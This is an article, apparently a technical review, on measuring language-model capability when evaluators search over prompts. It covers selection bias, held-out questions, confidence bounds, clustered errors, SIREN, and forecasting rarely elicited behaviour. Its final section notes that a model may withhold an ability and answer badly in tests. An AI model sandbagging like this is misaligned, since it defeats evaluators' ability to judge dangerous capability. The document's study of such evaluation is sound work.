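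The normal model gives a similar figure. A search closes a share $\sqrt{B}$ of the gap, where $B$ is the share of the variance between prompt scores due to real differences. In the invented example, choosing a prompt on five questions would close about 27% of the gap, and choosing on 200 would close 87%. The agreement with Perez and colleagues is partly luck, since they chose prompts by the probability that the language model assigned to the right answer, which carries more information than a score of 0 or 1.

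### Keeping the parts separate

A held-out score is reliable only if the search doesn't use the held-out questions. Mitra and Mahmud tested what happens when it does, using an optimiser on the hearsay task with 64 test questions. With the original prompt, the model answered 44 correctly. When they withheld the test questions from the optimiser, the model answered 47 correctly with the new prompt, or 73.4%. When they gave the optimiser the same test questions as feedback, the model answered 61 correctly, or 95.3%. The 95.3% score alone would suggest that the optimiser had nearly solved the task, but most of the gain over the original prompt came from exposure to the test questions.

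If the prompt chosen by a long search scores as well on the held-out questions as on the selection questions, the held-out questions may have leaked into the search, because some drop is normal, especially with few selection questions. The most reliable check is to write new questions after freezing the prompt. If the score falls sharply on new questions of similar difficulty, the prompt or the search probably depended on the old ones.

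Evaluators can also read the winning prompt or search it for copied text. Mitra and Mahmud looked for eight-word sequences that appeared in both a prompt and the benchmark. They found none in 16 of 19 prompts, and the matches in the other three were a stock mathematical phrase and a template of true-or-false answers. This check misses paraphrases, so they also told the optimiser not to reuse the story behind any question, even with the names changed.

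Copying answers into a prompt doesn't always raise the score. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used GEPA to improve an agent that searches a fixed collection of documents and writes reports with citations. The agent ran on GPT-5.4, and GEPA used 24 training tasks and 24 selection tasks. Nearly half of the winning prompt was a list of training questions with their answers. The average score rose from 0.672 to 0.874 on the selection tasks, but only from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 held-out tasks about other topics.

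The memorised answers couldn't have inflated the selection score much, because the selection tasks shared no topics with the training tasks. Lumer and colleagues also ran the old and new prompts on the 24 training questions, where the memorised answers should have helped most. The gain was 0.090, close to the 0.079 on the held-out tasks. They attribute the drop between the selection and held-out tasks to choosing among noisy scores on a small sample.

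This result probably differs from the hearsay result because of the scoring. Only the answer counted on the hearsay task, whereas the research agent was also scored on its citations. The agent already answered about 92% of the training questions correctly, and much of the remaining room for improvement was in its citations, so a list of answers could not help much.

Splitting the questions at random isn't enough if some of them share material, so Lumer and colleagues grouped questions by source article and kept each group in one part. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, recommends the same precaution. Two test items from one medical consultation share a transcript and a list of facts, so a search that uses one item also uses much of the other's material. Similarly, if a set of dangerous-capability questions has ten items about each laboratory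 procedure, the evaluator should split it by procedure.

A prompt can do well on held-out questions and still fail on other tasks. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, found that optimisers often add narrow rules as they correct individual mistakes, which makes the prompt longer and less useful on harder or slightly different tasks. One example, from a counting task, is a rule to treat tomatoes as vegetables. Such a rule can help on held-out questions from the same source, because they contain tomatoes too. If the evaluator cares about a wider set of questions than the benchmark covers, the held-out set should include questions from other sources.

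### The direction of the errors

van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, worked out how the observed best and the held-out score err as estimates of the true best. Let $\mu_i$ be the true score of prompt $i$, and $\mu_*$ the largest of these.

On average, the highest observed score does not underestimate $\mu_*$. In every test, it is at least as high as the truly best prompt's observed score, which averages $\mu_*$ over repeated tests. Its average equals $\mu_*$ only if a truly best prompt always has the highest observed score.

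The held-out score never errs upward on average. If $w_i$ is the chance that the selection questions pick prompt $i$, the expected held-out score is

$$\sum_i w_i \mu_i \leq \mu_*$$

because a weighted average can't exceed the largest value in it. The two are equal only if the search never picks an inferior prompt. The same holds for cross-validation, in which the evaluator divides the questions into several parts, holds out each in turn and averages the results. Neither argument requires the scores to follow a bell curve, and both work when the prompts share their questions.

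No other formula avoids the problem in general. Suppose one prompt has a true score of 0.45, and a second prompt's true score rises from 0.40 to 0.50. The best true score stays at 0.45 until the second prompt reaches that level, then rises, so its graph has a corner. The average value of an estimate changes smoothly as the true scores change, so it can't match the corner exactly. Van Hasselt cites a 1968 proof for two normal distributions and a 1985 proof that covers more options and other kinds of distribution.

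The two errors can differ greatly in size. In one of van Hasselt's simulations, a website split 300,000 visitors evenly among adverts with click rates between 2% and 5%. With 30 adverts, the observed maximum was the most accurate of the methods tested, and its bias was smaller than that of a standard form of cross-validation. With 3,000 adverts, each had only 100 visitors, and the observed maximum was the least accurate. When 1,000 adverts all had a true click rate of 50%, the observed maximum was more than 15 percentage points too high, while cross-validation had no bias because every choice was equally good.

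In the invented example, the true best score is 0.501. The observed best averages 0.012 above it, and a prompt chosen on the same 200 questions averages 0.491 on fresh ones, about 0.011 below it. Under the normal model, if the fresh questions are additional to those used to choose the prompt, the held-out score always has the smaller bias, because its shortfall is $\sqrt{B}$ times the excess of the observed best.

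If the evaluator has to take the held-out questions from the original 200, choosing a prompt on 100 and scoring it on the other 100 gives an average of 0.483, which is 0.018 below the true best. The observed best on all 200 is then the less biased estimate. For the second invented model, whose prompts hardly differ, splitting is still much less biased, with a held-out score about 0.008 too low and an observed best 0.038 too high.

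van Hasselt recommends calculating both kinds of estimate. If they are close, they are more likely to be accurate. If they are far apart, averaging them isn't a safe compromise, because one may be nearly right and the other badly wrong. For a danger threshold, the direction of the errors is useful in itself. A held-out score well above 0.50 is good evidence that some prompt in the set truly exceeds 0.50, since this kind of score tends to err on the low side. A held-out score just below 0.50 is weak evidence that none does.

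### What prompt searches achieve

In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) followed most of this procedure. They ran six models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, on seven HELM benchmarks with five prompting methods. The simplest was HELM's standard prompt. Another put the same instruction into a structured template, and a third added a request to reason step by step.

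The last two methods, BFRS and MIPROv2, were optimisers. BFRS collects successful answers to training questions, tries random sets of them as worked examples, and keeps the set with the highest score on separate selection questions. MIPROv2 also has a language model write new instructions, and uses earlier results to decide which combinations to try next. Both had at most 100 selection questions per benchmark, and the final scores came from HELM's test questions.

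Averaged over all models and benchmarks, HELM's standard prompt scored 60.5% and the structured template 61.4%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average to 66.2%. The two optimisers averaged 66.3%, almost the same as this instruction, which anyone could have written without a search. The optimisers also added more than 1,700 tokens (word fragments) to each question, compared with 164 for the step-by-step prompt.

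Aali and colleagues report that rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks when each model used its best-performing method. They also report the highest gains over HELM's prompt, which average about 6 points. Picking the best of the five methods by its score on the test questions reintroduces some selection bias, but the effect on the overall averages is small. Using the step-by-step prompt for every model gives a gain of 5.7 points, so picking the best method adds less than half a point.

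It can matter more for individual rankings. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, o3 Mini beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 77.1% to 76.3% with the standard prompt. Claude led by 79.7% to 76.2% when both used step-by-step prompting, so this reversal doesn't depend on picking a method after seeing the scores. On a test of medical calculations, Claude trailed by 13 points with the standard prompt but led by 35.3% to 34.7% with each model's best method. When both used BFRS, o3 Mini led again. The data support saying that the models are close on this test, but not that Claude is ahead.

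For GPQA, the training and selection questions total 448, and the test set has 446. For MedBullets, a medical benchmark, both figures are 308. These similar sizes could mean that the sets overlap. Aali and colleagues state that the optimisers never saw the test questions, so the match may be a coincidence, but comparing the texts would show whether it is. Even if the sets did overlap, the main result would probably stand, because an overlap would favour the optimisers and they gained almost nothing over the step-by-step prompt.

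*Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should optimise the prompt for each model before comparing models, because companies do so when they build products. The study tested five unnamed models from 2024 on eight datasets. The correlation (Kendall's tau) between the rankings before and after optimisation averaged only 0.23. With five models, however, swapping two adjacent models in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so noise among models with similar scores could explain part of the change. The study also ran each optimisation only once, and optimisation sometimes lowered a model's score.

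Repeating the search shows how much its result depends on luck. Lumer and colleagues ran theirs three times with different random choices. Held-out scores improved in every run, by 0.079, 0.112 and 0.130. The drop from the selection gain to the held-out gain varied more, from 0.034 to 0.160. An evaluator therefore can't measure the drop in one search and subtract it from the next search's selection score.

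Lumer and colleagues also tested how much of the gain required a search. They removed the memorised answers from the winning prompt and kept only its general rules, such as verifying that each cited page supports the claim. On 100 held-out tasks, these rules gave 57% of the gain, and the difference between them and the full prompt was small enough to be due to chance. People wrote down the rules only after the search had found them, so this doesn't prove that an expert would have thought of them unaided. But together with the results from Aali and colleagues, it suggests trying a few well-understood instructions before running a long search.

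More detailed feedback also helped. The held-out score rose by 0.075 on average when the optimiser received separate comments on each aspect of the agent's citations, but fell by 0.021 when it received only an overall score, with the same search budget. These figures come from two runs each, so they are rough.

### Score as a function of the search budget

Because the best score tends to rise with the number of tries, *Show Your Work* (2019) proposed that researchers report the expected best score for every number of tries up to the total they made. The paper dealt with training settings, but the method applies equally to prompts. In one of its comparisons, a simple text classifier scored higher than a neural network when researchers could try fewer than ten settings, and the neural network scored higher when they could try more. Reporting only the best score after 50 tries would have hidden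 the classifier's advantage at small numbers of tries.

The calculation needs no further testing. Sort the scores of the $P$ prompts from lowest to highest, as $s_{(1)}, \ldots, s_{(P)}$. To estimate the best score from a budget of $n$ prompts, imagine drawing $n$ of them at random and work out the chance that each one would be the highest. If the same prompt can come up more than once, the estimate is

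$$V_n = \sum_{i=1}^{P} s_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac{i}{P}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{P}\right)^n\right]$$

If each prompt can come up only once, it is

$$U_n = \sum_{i=1}^{P} s_{(i)}\,\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{P}{n}}$$

With 20 prompts and a budget of five, the top score gets a weight of 0.23 in $V_n$ and 0.25 in $U_n$. With a budget of 20, $U_n$ equals the best observed score, while $V_n$ is lower because it gives that score a weight of 0.64.

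Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) compared these two estimators and a third in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*. $U_n$ is unbiased but varies most from one set of tries to another. $V_n$ tends to be too low, but in their simulations it had the smallest average squared error. In an experiment with real training runs, $U_n$ also led more often to the wrong conclusion about which of two models was better. Dodge and colleagues therefore recommend $V_n$.

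"Unbiased" here refers to the best *observed* score for a given budget. Both formulas keep the selection bias when applied to selection scores. The table shows this in the invented example, where the evaluator runs every prompt on 200 selection questions.

| Prompts tried (invented data) | Expected observed best | Expected true best | Procedure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.478 | 0.471 | 0.464 |
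| 10 | 0.497 | 0.487 | 0.478 |
| 20 | 0.513 | 0.501 | 0.491 |
| 100 | 0.545 | 0.529 | 0.515 |

Someone who tries ten prompts would usually end up with one whose true score is below the danger threshold of 0.50. The procedure score reaches 0.50 somewhere between 30 and 40 prompts. An evaluator who expects attackers to try 100 prompts should therefore not rely on the score from a search of 20.

An evaluator can estimate the last column from data by also running all the prompts on the held-out questions. The evaluator sorts the prompts by selection score, calculates the weights as before, and takes the weighted sum of the held-out scores. This gives the average held-out score of the prompt that a search with budget $n$ would have chosen. The held-out scores aren't used to choose the prompt, so they introduce no selection bias.

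Running 40 prompts on 100 questions each takes about as much computation as running 20 on 200. In the invented example, it gives a slightly higher procedure score, 0.493, and leaves 100 of the 200 questions for the final score. Running 100 prompts on 40 questions each would lower the procedure score to 0.487, because noise would determine too many of the comparisons between prompts.

*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) provides some experimental support for trying more prompts. The optimiser did significantly better when it wrote five variants at each step and used selection questions to choose between them than when it accepted every rewrite. When it wrote only one variant and checked it against the current prompt, there was no significant improvement. The benefit seems to have come mainly from having more chances to find a good prompt, and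 less from rejecting bad ones.

These budget curves assume that the prompts are independent draws from one source. Twenty paraphrases written in one batch may come close to this, but an optimiser writes each prompt in response to earlier results. To learn how the optimiser's score depends on the budget, the evaluator has to rerun the whole search at different budgets. Gains can shrink quickly during such a search. Hu and Tang found that the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the current version.

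The formulas also can't predict how a larger search would turn out. The figure of 0.529 for 100 prompts assumes that the true scores of the 80 untested prompts follow the same bell curve as those of the 20 tested. The true best score might hardly rise if those 80 were minor variations on the same wording, but it could rise much further if one of them used a new approach that suited the model.

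## Putting a confidence interval on a selected prompt

A prompt's score on 200 or 300 questions could easily have been several points higher or lower with different questions, so an evaluator should report a range with it. The usual range is a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated tests. For a single prompt fixed in advance, the interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In the invented example, the observed best of 0.52 has a standard error of about 0.035, so the usual interval runs from 0.45 to 0.59.

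### Why the usual interval fails

The usual confidence interval does not correct for selection bias. Suppose all 20 prompts had the same true score and their right-or-wrong outcomes had a correlation of 0.5. The usual interval around the best observed score would then miss the true score about 21% of the time instead of 5%, almost always because the whole interval was too high. An ordinary one-sided lower bound, 1.645 standard errors below the best observed score, would be above the true score about a third of the time.

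Zhang and colleagues found the same failure in simulations with 500 questions and equally good prompts. With one prompt, the usual interval contained the true score in 95.7% of trials. With 50 prompts, it did so in only 49.3%, and every interval that missed was too high. The intervals missed because their centre was 4.3 percentage points too high on average. They weren't too narrow, since their standard error was 1.58 times the standard deviation of the observed best score across trials.

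### Bounds from the search data

Since the errors are lopsided, it makes sense to work out the lower and upper bounds separately. Take the lower bound first. Give each prompt its own lower limit, set so that it exceeds that prompt's true score only 0.25% of the time. That requires going 2.81 standard errors below the score. With 20 prompts, the chance that any of the limits is too high is at most 20 × 0.25%, or 5%. The rest of the time all 20 limits are right, including the winner's, which is

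$$0.52 - 2.81 \times 0.035 \approx 0.42$$

The winner's true score is then at least 0.42, and so is the true best, which can't be lower than the winner's true score.

The upper bound needs no correction for the number of tries. One of the 20 prompts is truly the best. The evaluator doesn't know which, but its identity doesn't depend on the 200 questions, so it counts as a prompt fixed in advance. Its ordinary upper limit, 1.645 standard errors above its score, is therefore high enough 95% of the time. The largest of the 20 upper limits is at least as high as that one, so it is also a valid bound:

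$$0.52 + 1.645 \times 0.035 \approx 0.58$$

Each bound holds with 95% confidence, so the two together hold with at least 90%. The lower bound is slightly lower than it needs to be, because prompts tested on the same questions tend to score too high or too low together. With a correlation of 0.5, a multiplier of about 2.65 would be enough, and the bound would rise to 0.43. The multiplier grows slowly with the number of prompts, reaching only 3.29 for 100.

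Both bounds assume someone fixed the list of prompts before seeing any marks. If an optimiser wrote the twentieth prompt after seeing how the first 19 did on the same questions, there are far more than 20 prompts it might have written, so a correction for 20 tries is too small.

#### Inference on winners

Economists and statisticians have looked for tighter intervals. The best-known proposal, by Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, starts from a conditional method, which finds the true scores that are plausible given that this option came first. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) shows that the method is simple when the scores are independent. For each possible true score, the method calculates a p-value for each prompt, the chance of a score at least as high as the one observed if that were the true score. It rejects the value only if the winner's p-value is less than 5% of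 the runner-up's.

The conditional lower bound for the winner depends heavily on the runner-up's score. Suppose each of the 20 invented prompts had its own 200 questions. If the runner-up scored 0.42, the bound would be 0.46, almost the same as the ordinary one. If the runner-up scored 0.50, the bound would fall to 0.33, and if it scored 0.51, to 0.14. When the top two scores are close, conditioning on which prompt came first leaves little information about the winner's true accuracy.

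Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey's hybrid method prevents this collapse. It first builds intervals that hold for all the options at once, then applies the conditional correction assuming the winner's true score lies inside its interval (*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, 2024). The scores must still be normally distributed, with variances and correlations the evaluator can estimate. In simulations for *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024), the hybrid intervals were narrower than those of another method that also starts from simultaneous intervals. Berman and colleagues found them more stable than intervals based on resampling, but wider than necessary.

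A newer method makes the selection partly random. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) report shorter intervals than existing methods, with choices nearly as good as always taking the top scorer. They mention top-ranked models on leaderboards as one use. All these methods are designed to cover the selected prompt's true score. A lower bound on that score also holds for the highest true score among the prompts, but an upper bound may not.

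#### Bounds for an open-ended search

Generalisation bounds extend the correction for 20 tries to searches that could have produced any prompt at all. Instead of dividing the 5% risk of error equally among 20 prompts, the evaluator divides it among all possible prompts according to a prior, a set of probabilities fixed before seeing the data. A language model can supply the prior, since it assigns a probability to any text. Natural, short prompts get larger shares of the risk and so need smaller corrections. For a prompt with prior probability $P$, tested on $m$ questions, a standard bound says that with probability at least $1-\delta$

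$$\text{true error} \leq \text{observed error} + \sqrt{\frac{-\ln P + \ln(m/\delta)}{2m}}$$

With 20 equally likely prompts, 200 questions and an observed error of 0.48, the bound on the true error is 0.65. That guarantees an accuracy of only 0.35, compared with 0.42 from the simpler correction.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried to make such bounds useful with little data. They used an optimiser to search for a prompt that would help Gemini 2.0 Flash recognise hate speech, with the bound as the quantity to minimise. Their prior was a language model given a one-sentence description of the task. The selected prompt, "Is this hate speech?", had an error rate of 0.112 on test data and an upper bound of 0.468 at 90% confidence. That bound looks too low, because they used a variant of the formula with a factor of two in its last term, and the published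 figure matches their data only if that factor is left out. Including it raises the bound to 0.61, which is above the 0.5 error rate expected from a coin toss.

Madras and colleagues cite earlier work by Akinwande and colleagues that obtained bounds within a few points of the test error, but with thousands of labelled images. They also describe Prompt Risk Control, which uses a separate validation set to put upper bounds on chosen measures of loss, including worst-case losses. Most evaluators will get a much tighter interval by testing the selected prompt on a few hundred fresh questions than by using a generalisation bound.

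### Bounds from fresh questions

Suppose the evaluator freezes the winning prompt and runs it on 300 fresh questions, and the model gets 147 right, or 0.49. The standard error is 0.029. The ordinary one-sided bounds are valid here, because these questions had no part in choosing the prompt:

$$0.49 \pm 1.645 \times 0.029 \approx 0.44 \text{ and } 0.54$$

This range is narrower than the one from the search data, but its upper bound covers fewer quantities. The selected prompt's true score is probably below 0.54, though one of the other 19 prompts may be better. The table shows which quantities each bound covers, assuming the procedure score refers to a search limited to these 20 prompts.

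| Bound (invented data) | Winner's true score | True best of the 20 | Procedure score | Latent capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.42 (search data) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| At most 0.58 (search data) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| At least 0.44 (fresh questions) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| At most 0.54 (fresh questions) | Yes | No | No | No |

The evaluator can therefore report that the true best score is at least 0.44, based on the fresh questions, and at most 0.58, based on the search. The evaluator should decide in advance which data to use for each bound, because picking the more favourable of two 95% bounds raises the chance of error above 5%.

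The procedure score has no lower bound in the table because the winner may be an unusually good result of the search.

The number of fresh questions determines what the test can show. A sample-size formula for comparing two models, from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapts easily to comparing one prompt with a fixed value. If the evaluator wants an 80% chance that the upper bound will fall below 0.50 when the true score is lower by $\delta$, the number of questions should be about

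$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.84)^2 \, s(1-s)}{\delta^2}$$

where $s$ is the true score. With 300 questions, the true score would have to be about 0.43 or lower. If it were 0.45, the evaluator would need about 610 questions.

### Grouped questions and repeat runs

The standard error of 0.029 assumes that the 300 questions are independent draws from the wider universe of similar questions. Test writers often produce questions in groups, such as several about one passage or one laboratory procedure. A model that misunderstands the passage may get the whole group wrong, so ten such questions carry less information than ten unrelated ones. Miller recommends a clustered standard error:

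$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}(s_{ic}-\bar{s})(s_{jc}-\bar{s})}$$

Here $s_{ic}$ is the mark on question $i$ in group $c$, and $\bar{s}$ is the average mark. For each pair of questions in the same group, we multiply their differences from the average, and the added term sums these products. If the model tends to get both questions right or both wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the marks within each group always agree, each group counts as a single question.

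In tests of Anthropic models, clustering the standard errors made a large difference on some benchmarks. On DROP, whose 9,622 questions cover only 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates each maths problem into several languages, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

Suppose the 300 fresh questions come in 30 groups of ten, and marks within a group have a correlation of 0.2. The variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large, and the bounds widen from 0.44 and 0.54 to 0.41 and 0.57. The same correction applies to the bounds from the search data. The correction works best with many groups, because a handful gives only a rough estimate of the correlation.

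Repeat runs have the opposite effect and narrow the interval, though less than the number of marks suggests. Running 300 questions five times produces 1,500 marks, but they are not independent. Miller advises averaging the marks on each question first, then calculating the standard error across the 300 averages. Repeat runs reduce only the variation between runs, so the gain has a limit. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so the variance between questions is one twelfth and the average variance between runs is one sixth. Two runs reduce the total variance by a third and four runs by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. With these values, five runs of the 300 fresh questions would give bounds of about 0.46 and 0.52 if the score stayed at 0.49. Treating all 1,500 marks as independent would give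 0.47 and 0.51, which is too narrow.

Zhang and colleagues ran a small open model, Qwen3-8B, ten times on each of 1,001 law questions under each of five prompts. In 11.6% of the question-prompt pairs, the answer was right in some runs and wrong in others.

Miller advises against trying to remove this variation by lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. If a model gets one true-or-false question right 60% of the time and another right 40% of the time, then at a temperature of zero it always gets the first right and the second wrong. In Miller's example, this triples the variance between questions, which repeat runs can't reduce. It can also change the average score. If the model's chances of success were spread evenly from one third to 1 across the questions, the average would rise from 0.67 to 0.75.

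For questions with one-word answers, Miller suggests scoring the probability the model assigns to the correct answer instead of a sampled reply. This eliminates variation between runs, but it relies on a kind of scoring that Hua and colleagues found unreliable.

Sometimes the evaluator wants to know whether the winning prompt beats the standard one. If both prompts are tested on the same fresh questions, Miller's method subtracts one prompt's score from the other's on each question and calculates the standard error of the mean difference. With 300 questions and a correlation of 0.5 between the two prompts' scores, that standard error is about 0.029. Treating the scores as uncorrelated would give 0.041.

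### How SIREN works

Setting aside questions for a final test uses each question only once. Zhang and colleagues designed SIREN to use the same questions for both choosing a prompt and scoring it, but never to use a question for both at the same time. SIREN starts after the prompt search has finished.

1. **Freeze the shortlist.** The search leaves a fixed set of candidate prompts, and nobody may add to it or edit it.
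2. **Split a separate set of questions.** SIREN takes questions that the search never used and divides them at random into a scoring half and a held-out half. It does this ten times, so a question can be in the scoring half of one split and the held-out half of another.
3. **Turn scores into weights.** In each split, prompt $k$ has a score $s_k$ on the scoring half. SIREN gives it the weight

$$w_k = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_{l} e^{s_l/\tau}}$$

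4. **Score on the held-out half.** SIREN multiplies each prompt's held-out score by its weight and adds up the results. The sum is the expected score of someone who picks one prompt at random, using the weights as probabilities. The final estimate is the average over the ten splits.
5. **Bootstrap over questions.** For each question, SIREN works out how much the final estimate would move if that question counted for slightly more. It multiplies these effects by random numbers from a standard normal distribution, adds them up, and repeats this 2,000 times. The spread of the totals gives the confidence interval.

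The formula in step 3 is called softmax, and $\tau$ is its temperature. A low temperature gives nearly all the weight to the highest scorer, while a high one spreads the weight evenly. (This is separate from the model's sampling temperature.)

SIREN uses weights instead of picking a single winner because, when two prompts are nearly tied, a small change in the questions can switch the winner, and the bootstrap in step 5 doesn't capture these switches. In simulations with two prompts and 500 questions, intervals covered their target as little as 89.8% of the time with a single winner, and between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time with softmax weights at a temperature of 0.1.

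Each question affects the held-out scores in some splits and the weights in others, and step 5 has to include both effects. When Zhang and colleagues left out the effect on the weights, coverage fell as low as 91.7%. Resampling the questions and repeating the whole calculation each time gave nearly the same intervals but took about 38 times as long.

### What the gap in the MMLU-Pro results measures

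Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on the maths and law questions of MMLU-Pro with 11 small open models. One search method tried random prompt configurations, and the other used MIPROv2 through the DSPy software framework. They ran each search with four budgets, from 500,000 to 6.5 million tokens, for a total of 176 combinations of subject, search method, model and budget. The separate set for SIREN had 1,251 maths questions and 1,101 law questions.

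The table shows how many percentage points each of three kinds of score was from a common reference. The repeated hold-out picks the prompt that scores highest on half the questions, scores it on the other half, and averages the results over ten splits.

| Subject and search | Observed best | Repeated hold-out | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Maths, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
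| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

The reference is the average result of SIREN's own weighting rule over 100,000 splits of the same table of marks. SIREN does the same calculation with ten splits, so its result would be close to the reference regardless. The 1.0 to 3.1 points in the first column should therefore not be read as the size of the selection bias.

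The weighting rule also gives a reference close to the shortlist's average score rather than the best prompt's score. These tests used a softmax temperature of 1, and scores lie between 0 and 1, so the weights are nearly equal. If two prompts score 0.30 and 0.40, their weights are 0.475 and 0.525. The same rule would give about 0.42 for the 20 invented prompts, almost exactly the average-prompt score, although shrinkage put the winner's true score at about 0.50.

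One of the 176 combinations shows how large this difference can be. For Qwen2.5-7B on maths, after a random search with the smallest budget, the observed best was 0.324 and SIREN's estimate was 0.213. The repeated hold-out, which never scores a prompt on the questions used to choose it, gave 0.323, so almost none of the 11-point gap between the observed best and SIREN's estimate was due to luck. A developer who used the top prompt would probably get about 0.32 on new questions.

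The averages over all four rows show the same pattern. The observed best exceeded the reference by 1.85 points, and the repeated hold-out exceeded it by 1.04. The hold-out has no selection bias as an estimate of how well its chosen prompts do, so its 1.04 points come from the difference in target. The other 0.81 points combine the selection bias of the observed best with the loss from choosing a prompt on only half the questions, so selection bias accounts for less than half of the 1.85-point gap.

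Zhang and colleagues address the mismatch in an appendix by comparing each method with its own target. They compare the observed best with the average score of the prompt that comes top when the questions are redrawn, and SIREN with the average result of its weighting rule.

| Method | Average error (points) | Average size of error (points) | Correct verdicts on whether the search helped |
|---|---|---|---|
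| Observed best | +0.22 | 0.22 | 165 of 176 |
| Single hold-out | −0.66 | 1.28 | 126 of 176 |
| Repeated hold-out | −0.44 | 0.56 | 148 of 176 |
| SIREN | −0.05 | 0.24 | 165 of 176 |

The last column counts how often each method was right about whether the searched prompts beat the default. Against the common reference, the observed best had been right in only 109 cases and SIREN in 167. So SIREN's large advantage in that comparison came from judging the observed best by a target it doesn't estimate.

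The figure of 0.22 understates the error of the observed best. To simulate a new test, the researchers resampled questions from their existing table of marks and treated each prompt's average in that table as its true score. The observed best is the highest average in the table, so no prompt that won a simulated test could have a higher "true" score, and the observed best's error could never be negative. The researchers also left out any luck already in the table. In the invented example, this kind of check would give an error of about 0.01, but the selection bias is actually about 0.02. If the same ratio held here, the selection bias on MMLU-Pro would be roughly half a point, which is consistent with the limit of 0.81 from the hold-out scores.

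Half a point is small because these tests had more than 1,000 questions. The researchers also ran an experiment on writing computer programs, which compared sampling temperatures instead of prompts and had only 64 tasks for the final scoring. The observed best was 2.6 to 2.7 points above the reference, while the repeated hold-out was about half a point below it. The temperatures seem to have been about equally good, so nearly all of the observed best's gap was luck.

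An evaluator who wants SIREN's result to reflect the prompt that would be deployed can lower the softmax temperature. At 0.1, prompts scoring 0.30 and 0.40 get weights of 0.27 and 0.73, and at 0.01 the second gets nearly all the weight. But as the temperature falls, the rule behaves more like simply picking the top-scoring prompt, and it has the same problem when scores are nearly tied.

#### The comparison with PromptEval

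Zhang and colleagues also compared SIREN with PromptEval, which estimates the scores of many prompts from a sample of the marks. They took PromptEval's highest estimate on each shortlist. For maths with DSPy, this estimate was more than eight points below the reference when PromptEval used 5% of the marks, and 1.3 to 2.0 points above it when PromptEval used 20% or more. With all the marks, it equals the observed best score. SIREN's estimate stayed within 0.1 points of the reference.

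This comparison has the same mismatch of targets. PromptEval wasn't designed to correct the highest score for selection, and Polo and colleagues recommend percentiles instead. Since the reference is close to the shortlist's average, PromptEval's estimate of that average would have been a fairer comparison. The eight-point shortfall is also odd, because even PromptEval's highest estimate was far below the shortlist's average. Polo and colleagues estimated the median well from about 200 marks, and 5% of the marks here is about 375. The shortfall may come from how the researchers fitted PromptEval to such sparse data.

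#### One search or many

SIREN's interval describes the shortlist from one completed search, so it doesn't cover the procedure score. To see how far the shortlist's score might be from the procedure score, Zhang and colleagues ran a complete search for Qwen3-8B on law questions ten times, with two random starting points for each of five sets of development questions. The prompts these searches returned averaged 35.2% on 200 further questions. The weighted rule from one of the searches scored 0.47 points lower, but the 95% interval for this difference ran from 2.98 points lower to 1.89 points higher. The researchers had hoped to show that the two scores agreed to within one point, but ten searches on so few questions weren't enough to do so.

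## Checking for abilities that no tried prompt reveals

More test questions improve the estimate of the true best of the 20 invented prompts, but even an evaluator who knew it exactly wouldn't know how much higher the model's latent capability is. The upper bound of 0.58 from the search data applies only to those 20 prompts, so a twenty-first prompt could have a true score of 0.70 without contradicting it.

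Latent capability can exceed the true best for three reasons. A better prompt may exist. The model may do better with tools, a better scaffold or further training. Or it may be withholding an ability, answering badly in tests although it could answer well. Each possibility needs its own check. For example, testing even thousands of paraphrases can't show what the model would do with a web browser.

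### Forecasting from the prompts already tried

The budget curves for the invented example predicted the best of 100 prompts by assuming that all the true scores follow one bell curve. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make an assumption about only the highest values. They wanted to predict whether a model that reveals nothing dangerous in a small test would do so after receiving far more requests. For each request they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that a reply shows the unwanted behaviour. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that one request in $n$ exceeds. They assume that for large $n$

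$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

and estimate $C$ and $k$ from the ten highest probabilities in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect this pattern but doesn't guarantee it.

Suppose, in another invented case, that one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01 and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.05. Then $-\ln Q$ falls from 4.61 to 3.00, or by 35%. If it falls by another 35% each time requests become ten times rarer, one request in 10,000 will have a probability above 0.14 and one in 100,000 will have a probability above 0.28. So even when very few requests in a test work more than 5% of the time, the results can be used to predict that rarer requests will work more than 25% of the time.

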